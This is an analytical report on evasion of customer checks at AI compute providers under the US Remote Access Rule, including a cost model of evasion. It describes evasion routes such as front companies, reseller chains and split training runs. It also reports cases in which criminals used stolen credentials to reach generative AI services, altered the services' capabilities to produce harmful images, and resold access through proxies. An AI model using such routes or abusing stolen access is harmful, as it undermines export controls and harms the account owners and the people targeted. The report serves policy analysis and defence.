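# Evading customer checks at compute providers, and how well the checks are likely to work

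## Customer checks at compute providers and what counts as evading them

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a provider takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Banks have long run such checks on people who open accounts. Governments have begun to want them from compute providers too, meaning companies that rent out computing power, whether the largest clouds or small operators with a few hundred chips. The main reason is export control. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and a number of other countries, but a company that cannot buy these chips can often rent them elsewhere. Much of this renting is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it.

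Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen wants to buy 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 data center chips to train a language model. It needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed some applications of this kind case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But licensed purchases are limited in practice. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship to China under license. Buying through a foreign subsidiary does not help, because the license requirement applies to companies with Chinese headquarters worldwide. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS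 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The company therefore looks to rent the chips from a data center in, say, Malaysia.

Several parties along the way have an occasion to ask who the company is:

- the chip maker or server builder, when the data center orders its hardware;
- BIS, if that order needs a license;
- the data center operator, when it signs a contract for capacity;
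- a reseller, meaning a business that rents capacity from one provider and rents it on to its own customers;
- the bank that handles the payments;
- the operator again, months later, if the customer's use changes or the contract comes up for renewal.

These parties have different information. The chip maker deals with the data center and may never hear of the company in Shenzhen. The reseller knows the name on the account, which may not be the user's, and the bank knows only who pays. Most ways to defeat a check rely on one party having the duty to ask and another having the answer.

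### What a check consists of

A full KYC check has four parts: identity, ownership, purpose and continuing monitoring.

An identity check confirms that the customer exists and is who it claims to be. For a company, this usually involves registration papers, an address and proof that the person signing is authorized to do so. If the Shenzhen company applies under its own name, the provider can decide on the application from this check alone.

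Checking ownership means identifying a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names appear on its documents. A firm properly registered in Singapore can pass every identity check and still belong to someone in Shenzhen. Someone can also control a company without holding most of its shares. For example, a minority shareholder with the right to appoint the directors, or a lender who can call in a loan, may decide what the company does.

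A customer's purpose is harder for a provider to verify. Customers of an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider run their own software. The provider can see how many chips are busy and how much data moves between them, but it does not usually inspect the program, so it starts from what the customer says the program is for.

Continuing monitoring covers changes after the contract begins, which a provider that checks only at the start would miss. A customer may come under a new parent company, sublet its capacity, or switch from running a small web service to a large training run.

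### The Remote Access Rule

The US rule now most relevant to the Malaysian rental is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the Remote Access Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and the comment period runs to January 19, 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

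The rule's central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, leads to customer checks indirectly, by requiring licenses for hardware. Anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for covered customers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case, according to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026).

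Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The National Law Review commentary estimates that 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold, so the company's 3,000 would have an aggregate TPP about four times the threshold.

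TPP is a rate, while a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is usually measured by the total number of FLOP used in training. A small cluster that runs for a year can perform as many FLOP as a large one that runs for a month, but only the large one may cross a TPP threshold.

A covered customer is a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The export regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5. The group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). For these purposes, China includes Hong Kong. The location of the staff or the chips makes no difference. A Berlin subsidiary of the Shenzhen company is a covered customer, while a Singaporean company with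 a Singaporean parent is not, even if all its engineers are Chinese citizens.

The words "to or for" extend the rule past the direct customer. In the preamble, BIS gives the example of a data center that rents to a company outside the restricted countries, when that company trains models for a covered customer, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that exporters will have to look further into customers than before. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that existing contracts may not give an operator the right to ask its customers who their own customers are.

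The rule also covers capacity spread over several buildings to stay under a threshold. It counts access across "linked data centers", defined as sites with physical or digital network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s in each of two linked data centers therefore has to add them together. Because the definition depends on the connection between sites, it is much less clear whether the chips are added together when a customer rents 500 from each of two operators with no such connection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also find it unresolved whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers.

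A note to section 744.24 turns the license requirement into a duty to check. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller of chips or servers must obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS says in the preamble that it wants to prevent avoidance through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight read the note as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

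Suppose the Malaysian data center orders another thousand chips. If its records show no covered customers, or only small ones, the seller can ship, subject to the separate license requirement for Malaysia described below. If the records show that the Shenzhen company rents 3,000 H100s, the seller needs a license, which BIS will consider case by case. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before proceeding.

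This presumption gives the rule much of its force, because a data center that keeps no records of its customers risks losing its supply of chips. It works less well against deception, because it penalizes missing answers far more than false ones. A data center fooled by a front company will answer the seller's questions fully and in good faith, and the seller's file will show nothing wrong. Red flags elsewhere could still establish a "high probability".

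**Duties after the sale.** BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips never move. An operator that bought its hardware lawfully, or acquired it from someone else, needs authorization before it starts providing covered customers with capacity above the threshold. Sellers must warn recipients about this (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). The requirement serves as continuing monitoring and puts the burden on the operator, which is best placed to notice a change.

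Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027, and stresses that applying by then is not enough. The provision does not define "significant", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS means the 12,000,000 threshold.

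The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a heightened risk that chips there will end up with prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These reports name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the number of chips and their TPP, so they create a record of who holds the hardware. The exemption does not waive the requirements of section 744.24, which WilmerHale says contains no exception for data centers that US companies operate.

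**The recommender exception.** Section 744.24 requires no license for computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products for an online retailer or videos for a social media company. The system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, it may not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer may have a valid claim to the exception, but the same chips can train a language model once the ranking work is done, and a report filed at the outset will not reveal the switch.

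### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission concerns data centers in the United States. Section 744.24 is built on the movement of goods, so it covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, but chips in a US data center have never left the country. The National Law Review commentary concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from a US facility. The Shenzhen company could therefore face a license requirement in Malaysia but none under this provision in Virginia. US operators can still refuse its business, and other laws, such as sanctions, may apply to particular customers.

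The threshold leaves out smaller rentals by design. The definition of a covered customer also leaves out any company that has neither its headquarters nor a parent in a D:5 country. A criminal group working through such a company in France could rent 10,000 chips without triggering section 744.24. Because the rule sorts customers by country, it gives a provider little information about whether a particular customer is dangerous.

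Two other measures would have filled part of the gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it appears never to have issued a final rule. As late as June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The second measure, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department license remote access itself. It passed the House in January 2026, according to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but had still not become law when the Remote Access Rule came out. It is also not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported in early December as cleared for the annual defense package.

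The missing statute matters because lawyers dispute whether BIS had the authority to issue the whole rule without it. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reasoned that a provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers.

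The objection is stronger against some parts of the rule than others. Requiring a license at the time of sale, based on what the buyer will do with the goods, is a familiar kind of export control. The claim that a data center "transfers" a chip when it accepts a new customer, even though the chip never moves, is harder to defend. If a court rejected only that claim, sellers would still have to ask about a data center's customers before each shipment, but an operator that already had all the chips it needed would have much less reason to keep checking its customers.

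### Avoidance, evasion and smuggling

Reports about Chinese companies and restricted chips often conflate three kinds of conduct that differ in legal status and provide different evidence about KYC checks.

Legal avoidance means obtaining computing power in a way the rules permit. Before November 2026, for example, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia that it could not buy. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes this practice as one of the rule's targets. Such a company did not need to hide, so its success in renting chips is not evidence that customer checks fail.

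Evasion means getting around a rule that is in force, usually by hiding a fact that matters under the rule. If the Shenzhen company rents its 3,000 H100s in January 2027 through a Singaporean firm that falsely tells the data center it has no Chinese owners, that is the kind of evasion KYC checks are meant to catch.

Chip smuggling involves moving the hardware itself. For example, a trader might declare that a shipment of servers is going to a Malaysian data center, then move them to Shenzhen without a license. The user then has the chips in its own building and doesn't need to rent them, so checks at compute providers can do little about smuggling, although a seller's questions about the supposed data center might expose the trader.

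Avoidance is harder to distinguish from evasion before November 2026 than these examples suggest. BIS now maintains that section 744.23, a control dating from 2023, already required a license where a covered company bought the chips or remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation. The National Law Review commentary treats the claim as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Chip sellers are still taking the risk seriously. Nvidia has said it will no longer supply buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Given BIS's own published advice, it seems fairest to count earlier rentals as legal avoidance, except where a covered company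 bought the chips or used most of a data center's computing power, and to treat those exceptions as disputed.

### Who might want to evade the checks

The people behind a hidden rental differ in what they can spend and what they stand to lose. State bodies, which include government agencies, armed forces and the institutes they direct, can supply convincing documents, keep a cover company going for years and accept a financial loss. Firms that want computing power for commercial ends have money and technical staff, but their investors, suppliers and foreign customers might drop them after a public accusation. Non-state groups include criminal organizations, terrorist groups and small private circles with harmful aims. Most have far less money and may need far less computing power, so a threshold set for large clusters may never apply to them.

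These categories overlap. A government can ask a private firm to rent on its behalf, and the firm's records will show an ordinary commercial customer. US policy deals with this by covering every company headquartered in a listed country, so providers don't have to prove a link to the state, but the policy also covers many businesses that have none.

### The main routes

Published analysis of evasion centers on five routes, which an actor can combine:

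- **False identities and stolen accounts.** The customer invents a person or company, or takes over the account of a real one that has already passed the checks.
- **Front companies.** A front company acts as the visible customer on behalf of someone who stays hidden. Its papers may be entirely genuine, which moves the problem from identity to ownership.
- **Chains of resellers.** Each business checks the one it deals with directly, and the user's name gets lost somewhere between the first contract and the last.
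- **Split training runs.** Structuring means dividing a large computing job into parts so that no part reaches a regulatory threshold. It is more useful with low-communication training, in which separate clusters train one model and exchange updates so rarely that ordinary internet links suffice.
- **Hosts beyond effective reach.** A third-country data center is a facility outside both the regulating country and the restricted customer's country. The Remote Access Rule applies to such facilities worldwide on paper, but BIS depends on sellers, operators and local authorities to learn what happens inside them.

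## Delay, deterrence and attribution as separate goals

Whether KYC checks work against these routes depends on the government's goal. It may want to keep computing power from a customer altogether (denial), make the customer wait for it (delay), persuade the customer not to try (deterrence), or find out who used it (attribution). The same check can serve one of these goals well and another badly.

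Denial succeeds if the restricted customer ends up without the computing power. Official statements usually describe this goal. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, BIS said of the Remote Access Rule that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through data centers in third countries. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the 2022 chip controls in even stronger terms, as an attempt to strangle China's AI industry "by choking off access to high-end chips".

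The number of applications that providers refuse is a poor measure of denial, because a refused customer can try another provider or buy smuggled chips. A better measure is the total restricted computing power that such customers obtain by all routes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted entities. If that is right, blocking cloud access will push some of them to more difficult routes, and only the total will show how many gave up.

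A check succeeds at delay if the customer gets the computing power, or finishes the model it wanted the power for, later than it otherwise would have. Emily Kilcrease described this goal in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), writing that a new round of controls was "intended to slow China's growth" in chips, supercomputing and AI. To measure delay, an analyst has to estimate when the customer would have finished without the check, which nobody can observe.

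Deterrence succeeds when someone who could have evaded the checks decides it is not worth the trouble. Success leaves few traces. A rise in refusals may even be a bad sign, since it shows customers are still trying. Better evidence would be a firm that could have rented through an intermediary but settled for slower domestic chips, or a data center that turned away a profitable customer it had doubts about. Deterrence can also target governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department says it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements.

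Attribution succeeds if an investigator can trace a rental to whoever actually used it. It should be judged by whether the investigator identifies the right user, how long that takes, and whether the evidence would support a penalty. Compute providers already hold much of the information needed, because they collect customer details and usage data for billing, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out.

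If providers have no duty to verify and report customer details, investigators may never see them. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. This became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. Such rentals were generally legal, but the case shows that people outside the provider could see little of how its chips were used.

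### One rental, four results

In the earlier example, a Shenzhen company rents 3,000 H100s in January 2027 through a Singaporean front company. The Malaysian data center files the front's genuine registration papers and false declaration of ownership, and the Shenzhen company trains its model over the next six months.

In 2028 a bank tells the Singaporean authorities about odd transfers. Investigators obtain the data center's file and find that the deposit came from an account belonging to a subsidiary of the Shenzhen company. The person who signed the contract turns out to be a former employee.

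The company got every chip it wanted, so the check failed at denial. The check delayed the company by perhaps two months, the time needed to set up the front. It did not deter this company, though it may deter others if a penalty follows and they hear of it. The check succeeded at attribution, but more than a year late. If the data center had kept no file, the investigators would have known only that a small Singaporean firm once rented many chips.

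An investigation can trace some of a company's ownership and funding without establishing who controls it. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, and a Malaysian affiliate bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment in three years, according to CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China*. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's filings list another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, as its sole owner. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*, citing CNN, reports that corporate records indicate funding from Alibaba, but the size of the investment and whether it gave Alibaba any control are unknown.

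The records contain names but don't show who is in charge. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). The main suspicion is chip smuggling rather than hidden renting. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia's own inquiry found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

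### What evasion costs

Deterrence is the easiest of the four goals to put into numbers. A simple model of what a customer pays to evade the checks is:

cost of evasion = F + mR + qL

F is the fixed cost of a cover, such as registering and staffing a front company. R is the ordinary rental bill, and m is the markup that an intermediary or a willing host adds to it. The chance of detection is q, and L is the customer's loss if detected, for example from forfeited prepaid fees, fines, and suppliers that refuse its business. The formula leaves out R itself because the customer would pay it anyway.

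The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates of real prices or risks. Take a rental bill of $50 million. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, assumed, this would pay for 3,000 H100s for about four and a half months. Let the markup be 20 percent, the cover cost $0.5 million, the chance of detection 0.3 and the loss $20 million. The cost of evasion in millions of dollars is then:

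0.5 + (0.2 × 50) + (0.3 × 20) = 0.5 + 10 + 6 = 16.5

The customer pays an extra $16.5 million for the same computing power, a third of its ordinary rental bill. This fraction is the evasion premium. The table shows how the extra cost and the premium change with the size of the bill and the chance of detection, with the other figures held fixed. The largest bill, $350 million, is Heim and Egan's lowest estimate of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run on rented chips in 2023.

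| Rental bill (R) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3.5 million (70%) | $7.5 million (150%) | $13.5 million (270%) |
| $50 million | $12.5 million (25%) | $16.5 million (33%) | $22.5 million (45%) |
| $350 million | $72.5 million (21%) | $76.5 million (22%) | $82.5 million (24%) |

Small customers pay the highest premium because the cost of cover and the expected loss are large compared with their bill. For the biggest customers, the premium is close to the markup alone, and better detection hardly changes it. These results assume a fixed loss of $20 million. If the loss were always 40 percent of the bill, the premium at q = 0.3 would be 32 percent for the largest customer and 42 percent for the smallest. Penalties that grow with the size of the rental therefore matter most for the largest rentals, which are the ones governments worry about most.

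Whether the cost of evasion deters a customer depends on what the computing power is worth to it. Suppose the $50 million rental would leave the customer $20 million better off than its best legal alternative, after paying the ordinary price. If the chance of detection is q = 0.3, evasion costs $16.5 million, so the customer goes ahead. It would stop only if the chance of detection rose above 0.475. If the loss from detection were $5 million instead of $20 million, even certain detection would not deter the customer, provided that it came after the work was finished, because evasion would cost only $15.5 million.

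A government may see some benefit in these costs even when they deter nobody. An article on the legal site JD Supra about the 2022 chip controls describes export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". By that standard, a check achieves something if it makes a customer pay an extra third for computing power, because the customer then has less to spend on other things.

### Where the formula misleads

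In the formula, detection is a single event that costs money after the work is done. But Heim and Egan stress that a provider can shut off access at any stage, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. A customer who loses access halfway through a training run also loses the computing power it still needed, though it may keep a partly trained model. The formula leaves out this loss, so it understates the harm early detection does to the customer.

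The chance of detection should also be measured over the whole rental. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. If a hidden customer on such a contract had a 10 percent chance of being exposed each year, independent of the other years, the chance of exposure over five years would be about 41 percent.

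Weak attribution also weakens deterrence, even if the chance of noticing something wrong stays the same. If investigators find the front company but cannot trace its owner, the owner can close it and start another. Suppose that $2 million of the $20 million loss falls on the front company and the other $18 million falls on the owner only if investigators identify it, which they do half the time. The expected loss then falls from $6 million to $3.3 million, and the total falls from $16.5 million to $13.8 million.

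Stricter checks are likely to raise the markup m as well as the chance of detection q, because an intermediary also risks a penalty and will charge for that risk. But intermediaries can also charge more when chips are scarce, so an observer can't easily tell whether a high markup reflects the risk of a penalty or a shortage of chips.

The formula is least useful for an actor who does not fear penalties. A government agency that can abandon one cover company and set up another may treat L as close to zero. Its cost in the example would then be $10.5 million whatever the chance of detection, and it may not weigh that sum against a commercial return. Checks can still deny such an actor the chips or delay it, but the threat of a fine will not deter it. A firm with foreign investors has much more to lose, and a small criminal group may not be able to afford the cover.

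### Is delay enough?

The argument for delay is that AI keeps advancing. A rival who gets today's capabilities in two years will by then face competitors with better ones, and the targets of any misuse will have had two years to prepare. Tan reports that proponents of cloud controls make a commercial case for delay, expecting restrictions to slow China's AI development and help American companies keep their lead.

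Thresholds can cause long delays while still leaving customers legal access to several hundred chips. Heim and Egan calculate that finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s. A covered customer who stayed under the Remote Access Rule's threshold with 757 H100s would need more than ten years for the same run. This is an upper limit, since the customer could add capacity elsewhere or settle for a smaller model.

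The main objection to relying on delay is that some capabilities stay dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so two years later, even if better models exist by then. Delay helps in this case only if people use the time to prepare, for example by developing vaccines or screening orders for dangerous genetic material. The delay may also shrink if developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing power, because a cluster that was once too small will become large enough.

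Delay is therefore a reasonable goal where the concern is relative position, as in commercial or military competition, but a weaker one where a single use could do great harm. There is no natural standard for how long the delay must last, though some research on detecting hidden training uses 18 months.

Another disagreement is about when to impose the restrictions. Heim and Egan argued in December 2023 against a blanket ban on rentals to China. They expected American developers to reach the next generation of models first and so see its risks first, and they thought the government could then quickly cut off access. Tan describes a similar argument for waiting, which is that the administration "can pull this lever only once" and loses leverage if it acts too early. A cut-off stops future training but does nothing about models already trained, so waiting for clear evidence of danger is risky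 if the rival is close behind.

### The case for leaving access open

Blocking rivals may be counterproductive if the goal is to know what they are doing. A Chinese developer that trains its models on an American company's cloud uses machines that US authorities can reach. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan maintains they have the technical ability to do so. Intelligence agencies might therefore learn how far a rival has progressed, and a ban would remove that source of information.

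Heim and Egan also listed lost intelligence as a drawback of a broad ban. They proposed that providers report every six months how much computing power they supply to each region. A sudden rise in rentals below the reporting threshold could then show that customers were splitting up their work, or moving small jobs abroad to free chips at home for training.

But rivals can also work out that Washington has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders. Tan thinks that Chinese companies most likely prefer data centers in third countries for this reason. If so, the customers that agencies most want to watch are the least likely to rent in the United States.

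KYC records identify a customer but do not show what it is working on. Issues in Science and Technology emphasizes this in answering the charge that such checks amount to surveillance. To learn about the work, an agency needs access to the customer's data or software, and Heim and Egan note that some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to make such access technically impossible. Learning about the work also does not stop the rival from getting its model.

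Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and there is little public evidence to settle it. The argument seems strongest for ordinary Chinese firms that rent openly from American companies, and weakest for military or intelligence bodies with something to hide. The Remote Access Rule may have accidentally strengthened the argument. Before BIS issued the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to consider renting inside the United States, and the rule does not cover US data centers. Some customers may accept being watched if the alternative is having no chips.

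### Where the goals conflict

Strict denial can make attribution harder. A customer that expects to be refused has no reason to apply under its own name and will look for a host that asks few questions and keeps few records. Heim and Egan warned that a blanket ban would shift demand to less-regulated states. The authorities might then block the rentals they could have traced and be unable to trace the others.

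For now the need for American chips limits this effect, since a host without customer records risks losing its next shipment. That risk matters less to a host that can buy Chinese chips instead. Tan reports concern that the cost of customer checks could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, but adds that Chinese suppliers face a severe shortage of AI chips for export. The conflict should therefore worsen if that shortage eases.

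Heavy penalties on hosts create a similar problem. They deter hosts from knowingly serving covered customers, but they can also discourage honest hosts from investigating their suspicions, unless prompt reporting earns lighter treatment. Suppose the Malaysian data center begins to suspect, halfway through the contract, that its Singaporean customer belongs to someone in Shenzhen. If it investigates and reports what it finds, it may lose the customer and have to explain why it accepted the false declaration, whereas it may keep the business for years if it doesn't look.

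Gathering intelligence can also conflict with deterrence. An agency that discovers a hidden customer may want to leave the account open and watch it. But to deter others, the government has to announce the case and impose a penalty, which may reveal how it found the customer.

Licensing can ease the conflict between denial and attribution, because a covered customer with a license can rent under its own name and leave a usable record. This works only if customers think they have a fair chance of approval. If BIS refuses nearly all applications, they will have little reason to apply.

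## False identities and stolen accounts

An individual or small business can open an account with a large cloud provider online, often without speaking to anyone, so someone who wants a modest amount of computing power does not need a front company. The main obstacle is then the identity check, which they can get around by opening an account under a false identity or by taking over an account whose owner has already passed the check.

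The Remote Access Rule seldom matters for accounts of this size, because they stay far below its threshold. Most of the cases below are ordinary fraud or computer crime rather than evasion of an export control, but they show how well identity checks work against people with a strong reason to beat them.

### What an identity check tests

Some providers ask for little. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a new customer of its Azure cloud must give an accurate name, location and contact details and accept the customer agreement. Stricter checks combine several tests:

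- **Document.** The customer sends an image of a passport or driving license, and software looks for signs of alteration. A good forgery may pass, and a stolen genuine document has no flaws to find.
- **Face.** The customer takes a photo or short video, which software compares with the document. This ties the document to a face, but someone may lend theirs for money, and synthetic video can imitate a live person.
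- **Payment method.** A card or bank account in the customer's name lets the provider rely on checks the bank has already done. A stolen card works until its owner or the bank notices.
- **Address.** A utility bill or an entry in a company register links the customer to a place. The details of real businesses are often public, so an impostor can copy them.
- **Device.** The provider looks at whether the connection fits the customer's stated location and whether the same device has opened other accounts. A connection routed through another country can hide where the customer is.

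All five tests check for signs that the applicant is a real person or business. A stolen identity belongs to a real person, so much of the evidence will be genuine. Combining the tests helps because an impostor has to make the document, face, card and connection all match. Image generators have made forgery cheaper, but their effect on the checks is hard to measure because providers can't count the forgeries they miss.

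Repeated attempts weaken a check further. Suppose a provider catches 80 percent of false applications, and that each attempt is independent. A fraudster with five stolen identities then has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one account. The provider can reduce that chance by linking the attempts, for example through a shared device or card. The device test is therefore useful even when it doesn't help identify the applicant.

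### Accounts opened under false names

A criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest beat a fairly strict check on a large scale. The group ran a paid service that made other criminals' malware look legitimate by signing it with code-signing certificates, which show that a program comes from a verified publisher. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) says the group had to pass detailed identity validation to get the certificates, and very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to do so. The group set up hundreds of Azure accounts and subscriptions and created more than a thousand certificates.

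Microsoft disabled accounts and revoked certificates, but the group kept adapting. In February 2026 it moved part of its operation to rented machines at another provider. Microsoft seized the group's website that May. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that criminals complained about trouble reaching the service, and that the group tried to move its customers to another code-signing provider.

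Fox Tempest's prices are some evidence that the identity check raised costs. Its customers paid thousands of dollars, whereas RedVDS, which rented basic infrastructure to criminals, charged as little as $24 a month. Microsoft attributes the difference to the obstacles that Fox Tempest removed for its customers. The two services sold different things, so the gap doesn't measure how much the identity check alone added to the price. Fox Tempest's customers were also paying for a specialist who could spread the work of beating the check over many customers.

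Fraudulent sign-ups for cryptocurrency mining more closely resemble renting chips. In a case US prosecutors brought in 2024, a Nebraska man registered many accounts with two cloud providers under various names and companies. Between January and August 2021, he used more than $3.5 million worth of computing power without paying and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He also persuaded the providers to raise his limits and defer his bills. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

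A state can maintain false identities for much longer. North Korea has placed workers in remote technology jobs at foreign companies, where they pose as residents of the United States or other countries and send their pay home. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States.

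Those workers had to get through hiring and then do the job, often supervised by a manager. An online cloud account usually gets less scrutiny. The scheme also earned money, so maintaining the identities was not a net expense for North Korea. But it depended on a helper whom US police could arrest, and investigators eventually found her. A state that wanted computing power could probably sustain dozens of false accounts in the same way, though the provider's limits on size would still apply to each one.

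Criminals can also have a supplier deal with the provider for them. BleepingComputer reports that Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, bought IP addresses in bulk from cloud providers and sold them, along with hosting, to people running investment scams. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its Chinese administrator in May 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the company supported hundreds of thousands of websites, which BleepingComputer links to more than $200 million in losses by Americans. Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN* reports that most of the virtual-currency investment scam sites reported to the FBI had links to the company.

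The bulk purchases that BleepingComputer describes were not account theft. Even a perfect check on Funnull would have left the provider with no record of the scammers behind it. The case is also weak evidence about access to AI chips, because a scam website needs an internet address and some hosting but very little computing power.

### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over an existing account never faces the sign-up check, and the provider's records name the victim.

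According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' access credentials that had been left exposed in public sources. They used the credentials to reach AI services that generate text and images, altered the services' capabilities and resold access. Microsoft's complaint alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

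Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and seized a website that the network relied on. Members began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. By late February Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It identified them through litigation and investigation, because the sign-up records pointed to the wrong people.

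Microsoft also claims a strong deterrent effect. The members' reaction suggests that they feared exposure, but the wider trade continued. In February 2025 the security company Sysdig reported more than a dozen proxies, servers that used stolen credentials to pass users' requests to an AI service and charge them to someone else's account. One proxy sold 30 days of access for $30, according to Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025). It handled about 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in four and a half days, which Sysdig estimates cost the account owners almost $50,000.

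Thieves can run up such bills quickly. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports 61,000 requests through stolen credentials in three hours in July 2024. It also describes another victim who faced a $30,000 bill after three hours.

Most of this use was unrelated to strategic competition. About 95 percent of the prompts Sysdig examined in 2024 involved role-play, much of it sexual. But one user at a Russian university used stolen Amazon credentials to work on a student project about a chatbot, at a time when Amazon and Microsoft restricted access from Russia. Stolen accounts can therefore get even a user with no special resources past a location-based restriction.

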